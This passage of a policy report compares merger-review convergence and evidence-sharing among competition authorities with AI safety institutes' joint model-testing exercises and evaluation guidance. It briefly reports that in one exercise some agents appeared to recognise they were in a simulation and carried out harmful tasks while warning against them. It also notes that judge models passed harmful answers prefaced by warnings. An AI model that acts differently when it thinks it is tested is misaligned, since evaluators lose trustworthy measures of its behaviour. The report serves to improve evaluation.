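| Thresholds count the target business and leave out the rest of the seller's group | 41% | 71% |
| Thresholds use objective figures | 66% | 70% |
| Companies can file on a good-faith intention to merge | 57% | 81% |
| No filing deadline where the law bars closing before clearance | 59% | 81% |
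| Companies can talk to the authority before filing | 70% | 86% |

All six figures rose, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries, so some of the increase may come from differences in who responded.

The 91% figure for local nexus is too high. In the same survey, 38% of respondents said that the buyer's local activities alone could make a filing compulsory, as in country F in the example. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 29% gave both answers. A few may have been relying on the exception that the ICN removed the following year, but it was narrow. More of them probably counted any local sales requirement as a nexus, even if only the buyer had to meet it.

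### Which practices lagged

Objective thresholds made the least progress of the six features, and some later reforms made thresholds less objective. Germany and Austria introduced thresholds based on the price of a deal so that they could review purchases of valuable companies with low sales, such as many young technology firms. Officials must decide what the true price is and whether the target is active in the country "to a significant extent". The two authorities' joint guidance on how to do this is more than 30 pages long.

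Anderson and Culliford saw these thresholds as a step backwards, and the thresholds do make filing less predictable. But Germany and Austria were also questioning an assumption behind the practice on nexus, that a company with few local sales is unlikely to matter to local competition. The ICN noted the issue in its 2017 revision but judged it premature to change the text.

Other gaps concerned speed and fairness. In 2016, more than 80% of jurisdictions had no special procedure for companies in financial distress, which may fail while they wait for clearance. In 37%, the authority could not end a waiting period early, even when it had found no problem. About a quarter of authorities did not explain their concerns to the companies before starting an in-depth review, and 39% did not let companies withhold documents covered by legal privilege. No respondent conformed with every practice, and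 overall scores ranged from 34% to 95%. When the ICN asked about obstacles, members most often named the difficulty of changing legislation and of winning support outside the agency.

### An econometric study of conformity

Evenett and Hijzen (2006) based a statistical study, *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews*, on the second business-funded survey, from 2004. The lawyers who ran the survey had sent questionnaires to the heads of all 74 member agencies and to one local lawyer or academic in each jurisdiction. The study used the published answers to 25 questions for 56 jurisdictions, which gave 1,279 usable observations. The questions covered review periods, filing requirements, transparency and whether countries periodically reviewed their merger laws. They did not cover nexus or thresholds, so the study cannot explain progress on those.

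Evenett and Hijzen used a probit model, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. In simplified form, it estimates the probability that jurisdiction *j* fully conforms on question *q* as

P(conforms) = Φ(*a_q* + *b·x_j* + *c·r_j*)

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The term *a_q* allows for some questions being easier to satisfy than others, and *x_j* represents the jurisdiction's characteristics, such as national income and the size of the agency's staff. The term *r_j* records whether the agency, an outside expert or both filled in the questionnaire.

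Reported conformity depended heavily on who answered. Agencies that answered alone reported higher conformity than outside experts did. The United States, for which only a private law firm had responded, ranked 26th of 56. Evenett and Hijzen estimated that it would have ranked eighth if one of its own agencies had responded. Adjusting for who answered moved 30 of the 56 jurisdictions by ten places or more. The 2016 figures also warrant caution because they came from agencies assessing themselves.

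Conformity was higher in countries where foreign companies bought more domestic firms. Agencies there handle more international deals, so common procedures may save them more work, and foreign lawyers watch them more closely.

Political pressure appeared to increase conformity with the recommended practices among the ICN's founders and reduce it among later members. Evenett and Hijzen could not observe this pressure directly, so they estimated it from how far foreign takeovers of domestic companies exceeded domestic companies' takeovers abroad. Founding agencies may have used the international standards to resist demands to block foreign buyers, while newer agencies may have been less able to refuse. Later members with larger staffs also conformed more, but staff size had no clear effect among founders.

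Among later members, those with close ties to the EU conformed more. Most other legal and institutional factors explained little, although some of the measures were crude. For example, an agency counted as independent if its office was outside a government ministry. Countries that had received technical help with merger control conformed less than others, probably because donors chose countries that needed help.

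The study compares countries at one moment, no more than a year after the ICN adopted the practices, so it can suggest which agencies found it easier to conform but not whether the ICN had changed them.

### Whether the ICN caused the change

International standards sometimes record what leading countries already do. If the ICN's recommended practices did this, high conformity in later surveys would reflect rules that existed before the ICN, and crediting the ICN for them would be a mistake.

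The deadlines for reviews fit this account fairly well. The ICN adopted the practice on review periods in June 2003. By January 2005, 41 of the 46 jurisdictions for which it had information completed initial reviews within six weeks, and 37 of 40 could complete extended ones within six months. Few are likely to have changed their deadlines in that time. Coppola and Lagdameo counted 27 members that improved their review periods over the ICN's first decade, but only eight of those changes brought a country within the six-week and six-month limits. More of the changes created fast tracks for simple cases.

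The ICN has a stronger claim to have influenced filing thresholds. At least some of the drafters endorsed rules that their own countries broke, so they were not simply describing their own systems. By early 2011, 16 members had dropped thresholds that worldwide sales or assets alone could trigger, and 13 had dropped subjective ones such as market share. Coppola and Lagdameo found no member that had moved from a conforming threshold to a non-conforming one. But only 30 of about 75 jurisdictions with compulsory filing fully met the recommended practice on nexus, and about a quarter of members with merger control met all four of the practices they examined.

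They also acknowledged that the ICN was not solely responsible for the reforms, because many were under way before it finished drafting its recommended practices and the European Commission also had a strong influence. Latvia's authority, for instance, modelled its reforms on EU rules and did not consult the ICN's practices.

But the EU had changed its own rules in response to the ICN. In 2004 it began letting companies file once they had a good-faith intention to merge, and it dropped its requirement to file within seven days of signing. The Commission cited the ICN's recommended practice on timing as an inspiration. Norway's authority was comfortable copying the EU rules because it assumed they followed the ICN's practices. The ICN could therefore influence countries that paid it little direct attention, if a large jurisdiction adopted its recommendations first.

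None of these studies compared ICN members with similar authorities outside the network, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The clearest evidence comes from reforms whose drafters named the practice they were following, such as the EU's change on timing and Romania's on nexus. In those cases the ICN supplied a specific text when officials were ready to use one. It probably also made some reforms happen sooner, but it could do little where a legislature was unwilling to act.

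### The 2019 framework on agency procedures

Companies cared about fair treatment, which the merger practices did not fully guarantee. The ICN as a whole had endorsed it, but no individual agency had promised it, and the practices did not apply to investigations of cartels or dominant firms. The network issued separate guidance on investigations in 2015. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) then published a survey of lawyers and other practitioners on how that guidance compared with their experience of the authorities.

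In June 2018 Makan Delrahim, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, proposed a Multilateral Framework on Procedures, in which agencies would commit to basic standards of fairness. He wanted a commitment firmer than another set of recommendations but short of a treaty. Other agencies preferred to develop the idea inside the ICN, and in 2019 the network adopted a revised version as its Framework on Competition Agency Procedures.

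Each agency has to opt in by name, and agencies outside the ICN can also join. More than 60 signed up. They commit to treating companies equally whatever their nationality, publishing their rules, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest. Companies under investigation should be told what the agency suspects, have legal representation and get a chance to respond. Final decisions should be in writing and open to review by an independent body. The commitments cover all the main kinds of competition case, but they are not legally binding and do not override national law.

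Each participant also fills in a public template explaining how its procedures meet the commitments. This gives lawyers and other agencies something specific to check, although the agency is again describing itself. A participant that believes another has fallen short can ask for a discussion, and the participants also meet to review how the framework is working. They cannot impose a penalty or refer the complaint to an arbitrator. A company that believes an agency has treated it unfairly cannot start the process and must either persuade another participating agency to raise the matter or use whatever appeal national law allows.

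## Whether AI institutes can converge on evaluation methods in the same way

AI institutes have begun to write common recommendations on how to test models, much as the ICN's members did for antitrust. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they published three joint testing exercises, which were meant mainly to compare their methods rather than to assess the models' safety.

### The joint testing exercises

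The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On a set of school maths problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore still measured 89.9% correct answers, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States.

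Staff exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the range across the three institutes shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

On a reading test, the institutes chose different prompts. The American institute refined detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four worked examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and no examples. The gap was not a bug to fix, because the American figure is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user and the British figure is closer to what it does with little help.

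The next exercise, in February 2025, dealt mainly with languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third language model classified each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and native speakers at the institutes checked the classifications.

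The native speakers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, and most languages scored slightly lower than English. They disagreed with the judge model on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the judge model accepted because of the warning.

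Translation also changed what the test measured. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". Another prompt tested whether models would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked. Vij and colleagues still attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' responses. That is reassuring, although most languages had few annotators and the results came from a single run.

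Britain led a smaller part of the same exercise on cybersecurity. This time members agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits these steps with speeding up the review, so members had already learned something from the pilot.

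By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing AI agents, models that use tools such as web browsers or code to carry out multi-step tasks. Every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Of the two models tested, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Human annotators disagreed with the two judge models on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Members now had to translate software tools as well as prompts. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

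Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the other set, on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, and varied the settings one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Changing the prompt made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis, unlike in the pilot's reading test. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second model's other settings already limited its randomness. In the fraud and leakage tests, Korea found that temperature made no significant difference. Institutes therefore can't draw up a short, permanent list of settings to standardise, because a setting that matters for one model or test may not matter for another.

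*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint exercise by the network as of November 2026. Some members have continued joint testing in pairs. In January 2026 Singapore and Korea announced the results of a joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer service tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

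### From joint tests to common guidance

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus and five open questions, which AISI set out in a blog post. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and check the results for faults. A test should measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the test's purpose. Evaluators should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

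Few evaluators would object to any of this, and almost any test could satisfy it. Members had not settled the harder questions, such as whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the tested ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what to prioritise on a small budget, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

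In July, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science went into more detail in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. The document excludes tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover much of the institutes' own work. Leaving out interpretation also keeps the guidance procedural.

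Evaluators should record why they are running a test, define exactly which ability it should measure, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures that ability. For instance, a high score on graduate-level science questions doesn't by itself show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

Under the guidance on comparability, evaluators should always grade answers with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings used to produce those answers when they want each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. By this standard, the pilot's different reading scores were legitimate, but the institutes were wrong to extract maths answers in different ways.

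Elicitation can inflate a score if evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final result. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three groups: two to five questions for early experiments, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These proportions are rules of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

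Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the test code version, every setting, and whether safeguards were on. They should record which company hosted the model, because the same model can perform noticeably differently on different hosts.

Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the standards agency that houses the American institute. NIST asked for comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and hoped for voluntary adoption, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's document draws on the draft's principles of comparability, realistic test conditions and cost control, refers readers to it for detail on most steps, and adds more specific advice for third-party evaluators. It also relies on a British protocol for elicitation and a Singaporean testing guide. These three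 countries had led the pilot, so the institutes with the most testing experience also had the most influence on the common text.

### How one model gets two scores

Suppose two institutes, North and South, give the same model the same 200 chemistry questions. North allows only short answers, accepts only a bare number, and gives the model one attempt per question. South allows long answers, accepts any clear statement of the right number, and counts a question as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. The table lists the changes from North's method to South's, one at a time.

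| Method | Questions solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| North's method | 130 | 65% |
| Accept correct answers in any format | 140 | 70% |
| Also allow long answers | 160 | 80% |
| Also allow two attempts (South's method) | 172 | 86% |

If a government requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 75%, the model would need them based on South's figure but not North's, even though both institutes could truthfully say they had used the same benchmark.

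The July guidance would remove only part of the 21-point gap. Common grading would recover the ten correct answers that North rejected for their format, but the guidance lets evaluators choose the length limit and the number of attempts, provided they document their choices. The length limit is a mistake if North wants to know the most the model can do, but it may be reasonable if the real product also gives short answers. The right number of attempts depends on the risk being tested. One attempt shows how reliably the model helps, while two may be more relevant if the concern is a criminal who can ask again.

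Chance matters less here. If each question counts as an independent trial, a score of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. NIST has proposed a more precise approach in AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores that uses data from 22 models. But better statistics can't make North's and South's scores comparable if the two institutes measure different things.

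### How far the conditions for merger convergence apply

AI institutes face a technical problem at least as clear as the one the ICN's founders faced. Competition authorities could still review a merger under their own filing rules, but an institute can do little with a partner's evaluation score unless it knows how the partner obtained it.

AI institutes face less pressure from private companies to converge than antitrust agencies did. Merging companies couldn't avoid the burden of differing national rules, but AI developers can often limit the burden of different tests by choosing which institutes to work with. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), favours developing evaluation science, best practice and tools alongside longer-term standards. Common methods would probably save its members some work, but a developer can also benefit from differences between tests if it can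 quote the most favourable score. Independent evaluators are more like the lawyers who pushed for merger reform, because they see where methods clash, but they tend to be short of money, as the July document acknowledges several times.

Competition authorities use their merger procedures every week, so officials quickly notice a rule that doesn't work. AI institutes test models regularly on their own but less often together. Their joint work has led to better methods. After the language exercise, for instance, members added a second judge model and stopped showing annotators the judges' verdicts on their main worksheet. If the exercises have stopped, members will have fewer chances to learn this way.

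AI institutes can change their methods more easily than competition authorities can. A new merger threshold often needs a legislative vote, whereas an institute can change its prompts or record-keeping by itself. The EU AI Office could also expect developers to follow similar methods. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The Office has used these methods itself, as one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

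Some members have less to change because they don't run the joint tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading method. The published records don't show whether Kenya and Canada preferred this arrangement or lacked the means to do more. A network could adopt uniform methods while the few institutes that run the tests make most of the decisions about them.

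Neither the February statement nor the July document includes a way to measure adoption. The July document also contains no specific recommendations for the institutes themselves. Australia's government published it as guidance for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The ICN's members recommended changes to their own procedures, so outsiders could check whether the members had made those changes.

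### How quickly test methods age

A good merger rule can last for many years, and most of the ICN's original text was still usable when it was revised in 2017. But AI benchmarks can lose their value within months. The pilot's maths and reading tests were probably already too easy to distinguish between the best models when the institutes used them in November 2024. Less than a year later, members needed new tasks, tools and grading instructions for agents.

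The July document shows how guidance can fall behind. Members completed it a year after their joint exercise on agents, yet it mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions. AISI says they plan to cover agents next. Evaluators will still need to keep logs and hold back questions for the final score when today's tests are obsolete, so a network that wants its recommendations to last should standardise these practices and let members replace the tests more often.

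Keeping questions secret also keeps a test useful for longer, because developers can't train a model on them in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST has started a programme that tests models on hidden data, beginning with models that process both images and text. But secrecy makes it harder for other institutes to inspect the questions or repeat the test. Members could share hidden questions with a few trusted partners and publish the grading rules, though this would limit public scrutiny somewhat.

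### Why some tests should stay different

Uniform methods are riskier in AI testing than in merger procedure, because two institutes that use the same questions, prompts and grader will probably make the same mistakes. Competition authorities can both finish their initial reviews within six weeks and still study a deal in different ways.

The joint exercises contained several such mistakes. One hacking puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test environment apparently couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. Any institute that reused these puzzles without reading the transcripts would have underestimated the models, and agreement between institutes would have made the wrong score look more reliable. Similarly, if the institutes shared a judge model that relies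 on warnings, their scores would all be wrong in the same direction.

Institutes that use different tests can catch dangerous abilities that they would miss if they all used the same one. Suppose each of two tests has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their failures are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If the tests are identical and fail in identical ways, both will miss it one time in five. Real tests fall somewhere in between, because institutes often use the same public tasks and similar techniques.

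A single standard test would also give developers one target to train for, and models might learn to recognise it. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found a few cases in which an agent appeared to realise it was in a simulation. In some of these, the agent carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in real life. Using different test environments would make this recognition harder to exploit.

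AI safety institutes have kept their tests partly separate before. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results from "separate but complementary tests" of the same Anthropic model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). In the agent exercise, France tried a different judge prompt on a model of its own choice while the main tests continued as planned. NIST (2026) has designed a testing framework that users can adapt, because methods vary considerably between applications.

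When institutes use different methods, they can't easily tell whether a difference in scores comes from the methods or from the models. A sensible compromise would be for every institute to run a small common set of tests with agreed grading, alongside tests it designs itself. Institutes could use the common tests to check whether they measure alike, while their own tests would have a better chance of finding what the common ones miss.

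### What an adoption survey would have to ask

Competition authorities tended to rate themselves generously, so a survey of AI institutes should ask about evaluations they have completed and request evidence for each answer.

| Question about each recent evaluation | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| Did you record the purpose and the ability you wanted to measure before the test? | A dated plan |
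| Who designed the tasks, ran the model and graded the answers? | The organisations responsible for each step |
| Which model version, host, prompts, length limit, temperature, number of attempts and safeguards did you use? | The settings file |
| Did you tune your prompts on questions that you left out of the final score? | A record of how you split the questions |
| How often did people disagree with the automatic grader in each language? | The sample size and the rate of disagreement |
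| Has another institute repeated the test? | Both scores, with their uncertainty |
| When did you last revise or retire the test, and why? | The version history |
| Which parts do you deliberately keep different from other members' tests? | A short explanation |

The question about who did what would separate institutes that run models from those that contribute translations or tasks, so that an institute that ran no models isn't counted as failing to follow advice on settings. The last question matters because a survey that rewarded only similarity would discourage useful variety.

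The network has only ten members, so each institute accounts for ten percentage points of any total. The network should therefore publish each institute's answers separately where security allows. It should also invite third-party evaluators to answer, since the July document is for them. Outside experts should be asked to check a sample of the evidence.

AI institutes could also measure convergence directly, which competition authorities can hardly do. Once a year, every member that can run a model could test the same open model on the same new questions, first with its own methods and then with agreed grading and settings. The gap between members' scores in the first round would show how much their usual practices differ, and how far it narrowed in the second would show how much of that difference they can remove.

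## How competition authorities exchange confidential evidence

Two agencies that use the same methods may still be unable to share evidence. Regulators get much of their information about a company from the company itself, often by legal compulsion, and confidentiality rules limit what they can do with it. Competition authorities have looked for ways around this problem since the early 1990s, and the one that works most often is asking the company for permission to share the evidence.

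### Public information, agency views and company secrets

Authorities can sort what they know about a case into three grades. One is public information, such as published decisions, court records and company accounts. None of the authorities that answered a 2019 OECD/ICN survey mentioned any legal restriction on sharing it (OECD/ICN, 2021). An authority may still need a foreign colleague's help to find a court document that isn't online, or to read one in another language.

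Agency views are what officials think and plan. They include the existence of an open investigation, the likely decision date, the market definition, possible remedies, and the theory of harm, which is the agency's account of how a merger or practice would damage competition. Many authorities can share these views at their discretion. Others can share them only within a regional network, or want a guarantee about how the recipient will use them.

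Company secrets include prices, costs, customer lists, strategy papers and confessions by cartel members. An authority normally holds them on condition that it protects them.

Officials can find it hard to discuss their agency's views without revealing company secrets. An official reviewing a merger between two makers of drilling equipment might tell a foreign colleague that she considers them close rivals. She couldn't add that managers at one company wrote in internal emails that the other was the only bidder they feared. Her colleague would have to find similar evidence or trust her judgment.

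Countries also define confidentiality differently. Some look at a document's content, while others look at how or why the authority obtained it, or what stage the case has reached. In some countries, anything an authority obtains by compulsion is confidential, even if it is harmless. OECD/ICN found that exchanges take more staff time because of these differences, since each side has to learn the other's rules before it can safely send anything.

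### The secrecy laws

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers in advance and says that none of the material they file "may be made public", except where it is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding. Two federal appeals courts ruled in 1985 that this prevented the FTC from giving merger files even to the attorneys general of American states. The FTC and the Justice Department read the law as barring disclosure to foreign authorities too, and they treat even the existence of a filing as confidential.

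Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 bars British authorities from disclosing information they have obtained about a business while that business exists, unless an exception applies. An official who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to two years. One exception is the company's consent. Another is a legal gateway for overseas authorities. A gateway is a provision that lets an agency pass information to a named kind of recipient for a named purpose. The 2002 version of the overseas gateway could cover cartel evidence but not material from merger reviews.

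The EU's merger regulation allows information to be used only for the request, investigation or hearing for which the European Commission acquired it. A similar rule applies to evidence about cartels and abuse of dominance. The EU treaty also binds officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. Authorities inside the EU exchange evidence under separate rules.

Authorities have their own reasons to keep evidence confidential. Companies that fear disclosure withhold information, as the ICN recognises in its merger practices, and foreign counterparts will stop sending sensitive material to an authority that leaks.

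### The 1991 agreement between the US and the European Commission

In September 1991 the US government and the European Commission signed an agreement to notify each other of cases that affected the other's important interests, share information and coordinate related investigations. The agreement also provided for comity, under which one authority takes the other's interests into account.

France challenged the agreement at the EU's Court of Justice, with support from Spain and the Netherlands. In August 1994 the Court annulled the Commission's act concluding it. Under the treaty, the Commission could negotiate such agreements, but only the Council, which represents the member governments, could conclude them. The Court had no objection to antitrust cooperation as such, and in April 1995 the Council and the Commission approved the agreement together.

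The agreement lets either side withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would conflict with its important interests. The recipient must protect what it receives as far as it can, and neither side has to act against its existing laws. American officials therefore could not share merger filings unless the companies agreed. Officials could usefully discuss their agencies' views, but they needed consent to exchange the evidence behind them.

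Lawyers call this a first-generation agreement, and authorities have since signed many like it. OECD/ICN counted at least 180 memoranda between agencies by April 2017, most of which were expressions of good intent. Agreements between two countries were among the most widely available legal bases for cooperation in the 2019 survey, but authorities rated national laws and waivers as more relevant and used them more often.

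### How a waiver works

Secrecy rules mainly protect the company that supplied the information, so the company can usually waive them. The ICN has published a Model Merger Confidentiality Waiver. A company that uses it names the merger and the authorities concerned, and allows them to discuss and exchange its confidential information. The receiving authority must protect the material under its own law. The waiver doesn't allow the authorities to show the material to the public or to competitors.

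A waiver covers only the company that signs it. If a customer has given an authority data on its purchases, the authority needs a separate waiver from the customer to share them. Companies can also negotiate a waiver's scope, for instance to exclude legal advice. Authorities told the OECD and ICN that these negotiations sometimes took longer than their deadlines allowed.

In the 2019 survey, 43 authorities said they could use waivers and five said they could not. Only 25 of the 43 actively sought them. Of those that had tried, 79% reported no difficulty. But authorities probably ask more often when they expect the company to agree, so we can't infer from that figure how many companies would consent if every authority asked.

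### United Technologies and Goodrich

Waivers from the companies allowed three authorities to exchange evidence about a merger between American aircraft suppliers. United Technologies agreed in September 2011 to buy Goodrich for about $18 billion, and the US Justice Department, the European Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau all reviewed the deal. The companies notified the Commission in February 2012, and it opened an in-depth investigation in March.

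With waivers in place, officials could compare the companies' documents and data as well as their own conclusions. That helps with market definition, which in this industry can depend on technical details such as which generators suit which aircraft. Two agencies working from separate evidence might easily have defined the markets differently. The American and European reviews both found problems in aircraft generators and engine control systems.

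The authorities also agreed on the main remedies, which required United Technologies to sell Goodrich's generator business and an engine control business. Agreement matters because a company can't sell the same factory to two buyers, or sell it to satisfy one authority and keep it to satisfy another. The remedies did not have to be identical, and the Commission also wanted terms that protected the engine maker Rolls-Royce's access to Goodrich's research on fuel nozzles.

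On 26 July 2012 the Justice Department and the Commission announced their decisions. Canada's authority required no remedy of its own, because the American and European remedies dealt with its concerns. The companies completed the deal the same day.

The agencies might have reached similar conclusions without waivers, because their legal tests had grown closer since the General Electric and Honeywell case. But they would have found it much harder to coordinate remedies and timing without sharing evidence.

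### Agreements that don't require consent

A second-generation agreement lets authorities exchange company secrets without the company's permission. OECD/ICN counted at most seven such agreements, depending on the definition. They include those between Australia and New Zealand, between Canada and New Zealand, and among five Nordic countries.

The United States made such agreements possible with the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994. It allows the FTC and the Justice Department to share evidence from their files with a foreign partner and to gather new evidence on the partner's behalf, even when the conduct under investigation doesn't break American law. The partner must offer comparable help and protect the evidence about as well as American law does. The Act excludes merger filings, which are still covered by the secrecy rule of 1976.

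Only Australia has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, as far as OECD/ICN could establish in 2021. The agreement dates from April 1999, and *Antitrust Cooperation Agreements*, the US Department of Justice's online list, still includes it. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review American antitrust law, suggested that one reason other countries had held back was that the Act seemed to require partners to accept that the United States might sometimes use their evidence outside antitrust cases. The commission recommended that Congress clarify the Act on this point.

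The EU and Switzerland signed a narrower agreement in 2013, which came into force in December 2014. The authorities can exchange evidence they already hold but can't ask each other to collect more. Without the consent of the company that provided the evidence, they can exchange it only when both are investigating the same or related conduct. They always need consent to exchange anything a company submitted in a leniency application or a settlement. They can't use the exchanged evidence to punish individuals.

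The OECD Council adopted a recommendation on 16 September 2014, replacing one from 1995, to encourage more legal gateways. Under it, governments should consider laws that let authorities exchange confidential information without consent, subject to safeguards. The receiving authority should use the information only for the original purpose, resist requests from third parties and tell the sender about any leak. The sender should normally then tell the company. Governments can keep special rules for leniency material. The recommendation isn't binding, and a later OECD review found it still relevant but not fully implemented.

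Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US set out a more ambitious plan in September 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities* includes a model agreement that would allow authorities to share confidential evidence, take testimony and carry out searches for one another. But the framework is a non-binding memorandum. The authorities undertook only to negotiate agreements as close to the model as their laws permit, and by December 2020 they had not signed any.

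Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets its competition authority use compulsory powers to help foreign authorities under certain conditions. The British and Canadian authorities also signed a memorandum on closer cooperation in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority and Commissioner of Competition signed Memorandum of Understanding*. Any new American agreement on evidence-sharing would still have to satisfy the 1994 Act, unless Congress changed it.

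The newest major agreement, between the EU and the UK, is more cautious. The UK Government's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026) states that the two sides signed it on 25 February 2026 and that it was not yet in force when the British government presented it to Parliament that April. EUbusiness reported that the two sides will notify each other of significant cases and coordinate where necessary, but companies must still consent before authorities share their confidential information.

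Authorities may use the confidential evidence they receive only to enforce competition law, according to Mondaq's *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement*, and they need written approval to pass it to another country. In some circumstances they can use it against individuals. Freshfields' *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement* says British cartel offenders can face up to five years in prison. It also says an authority can attach its own conditions to any evidence it sends.

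Before Brexit, British officials could exchange confidential evidence with EU authorities and get their help in collecting more. Wolters Kluwer's *Coordination Across the Channel* notes that the new UK-EU agreement leaves out both. The UK and the EU had applied the same competition rules for decades, so unfamiliar law or a lack of contacts can hardly explain why they still require consent for exchanging confidential evidence.

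| Instrument | Must the company consent to the exchange of its secrets? | What can authorities exchange? | What can the recipient do with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–EC agreement, 1991 | Yes | Mainly public information and agency views | Use it in competition cases and keep it confidential |
| Waiver | Yes | Whatever the company specifies | Use it in the case that the waiver names |
| US–Australia agreement, 1999 | No | Evidence on file and newly gathered evidence, but not US merger filings | Enforce antitrust law, with limited exceptions |
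| EU–Switzerland agreement, 2013 | No, except for leniency and settlement material | Evidence already on file | Pursue the same or related conduct, but not punish individuals |
| Five-country framework, 2020 | No, under the model agreement | Evidence on file, testimony and the results of searches, under the model | Depends on the agreements that follow |
| UK–EU agreement, 2026 | Yes | Agency views, and company secrets with consent | Enforce competition law, sometimes against individuals |

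Outside regional networks, very few authorities can exchange company secrets without a waiver. Only seven told the OECD and ICN in 2019 that they could, one more than in 2012. Several of those with this power rarely used it, especially when they could get a waiver instead.

### The marine hose cartel

Oil companies use marine hose to move oil between tankers and storage facilities. For years, a group of European and Japanese manufacturers secretly divided up customers and fixed prices. One member, Yokohama Rubber, confessed to the European Commission in return for immunity from fines.

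Authorities in several countries needed to act at the same time, because a raid in one country would have given cartel members elsewhere a chance to destroy their records. On 2 May 2007 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of eight executives who had travelled to the United States for a cartel meeting in Houston. British and European Commission officials searched premises in Europe as part of the same operation.

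Each authority then continued with its own case. Three British executives made plea deals in the United States that let them return to Britain and plead guilty there. In 2008 they became the first people convicted of the UK's criminal cartel offence. In January 2009 the Commission fined five groups of companies about €131 million, while Yokohama paid nothing.

Authorities need little confidential information to carry out same-day raids. They have to know which companies to visit, where the evidence probably is and when to arrive. British and European authorities carried out same-day raids on makers of fragrances and on makers of construction chemicals years before the UK and the EU signed their new agreement, according to White & Case's *Bridging the Channel*.

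### Why leniency applicants hold back

Leniency programmes offer immunity or lower fines to cartel members that confess. The OECD (2025) found that all 37 governments that answered a 2024 survey on their cartel rules had such a programme, as did the EU. But immunity from one authority doesn't bind another, so a company that has operated a cartel in ten countries may have to apply ten times.

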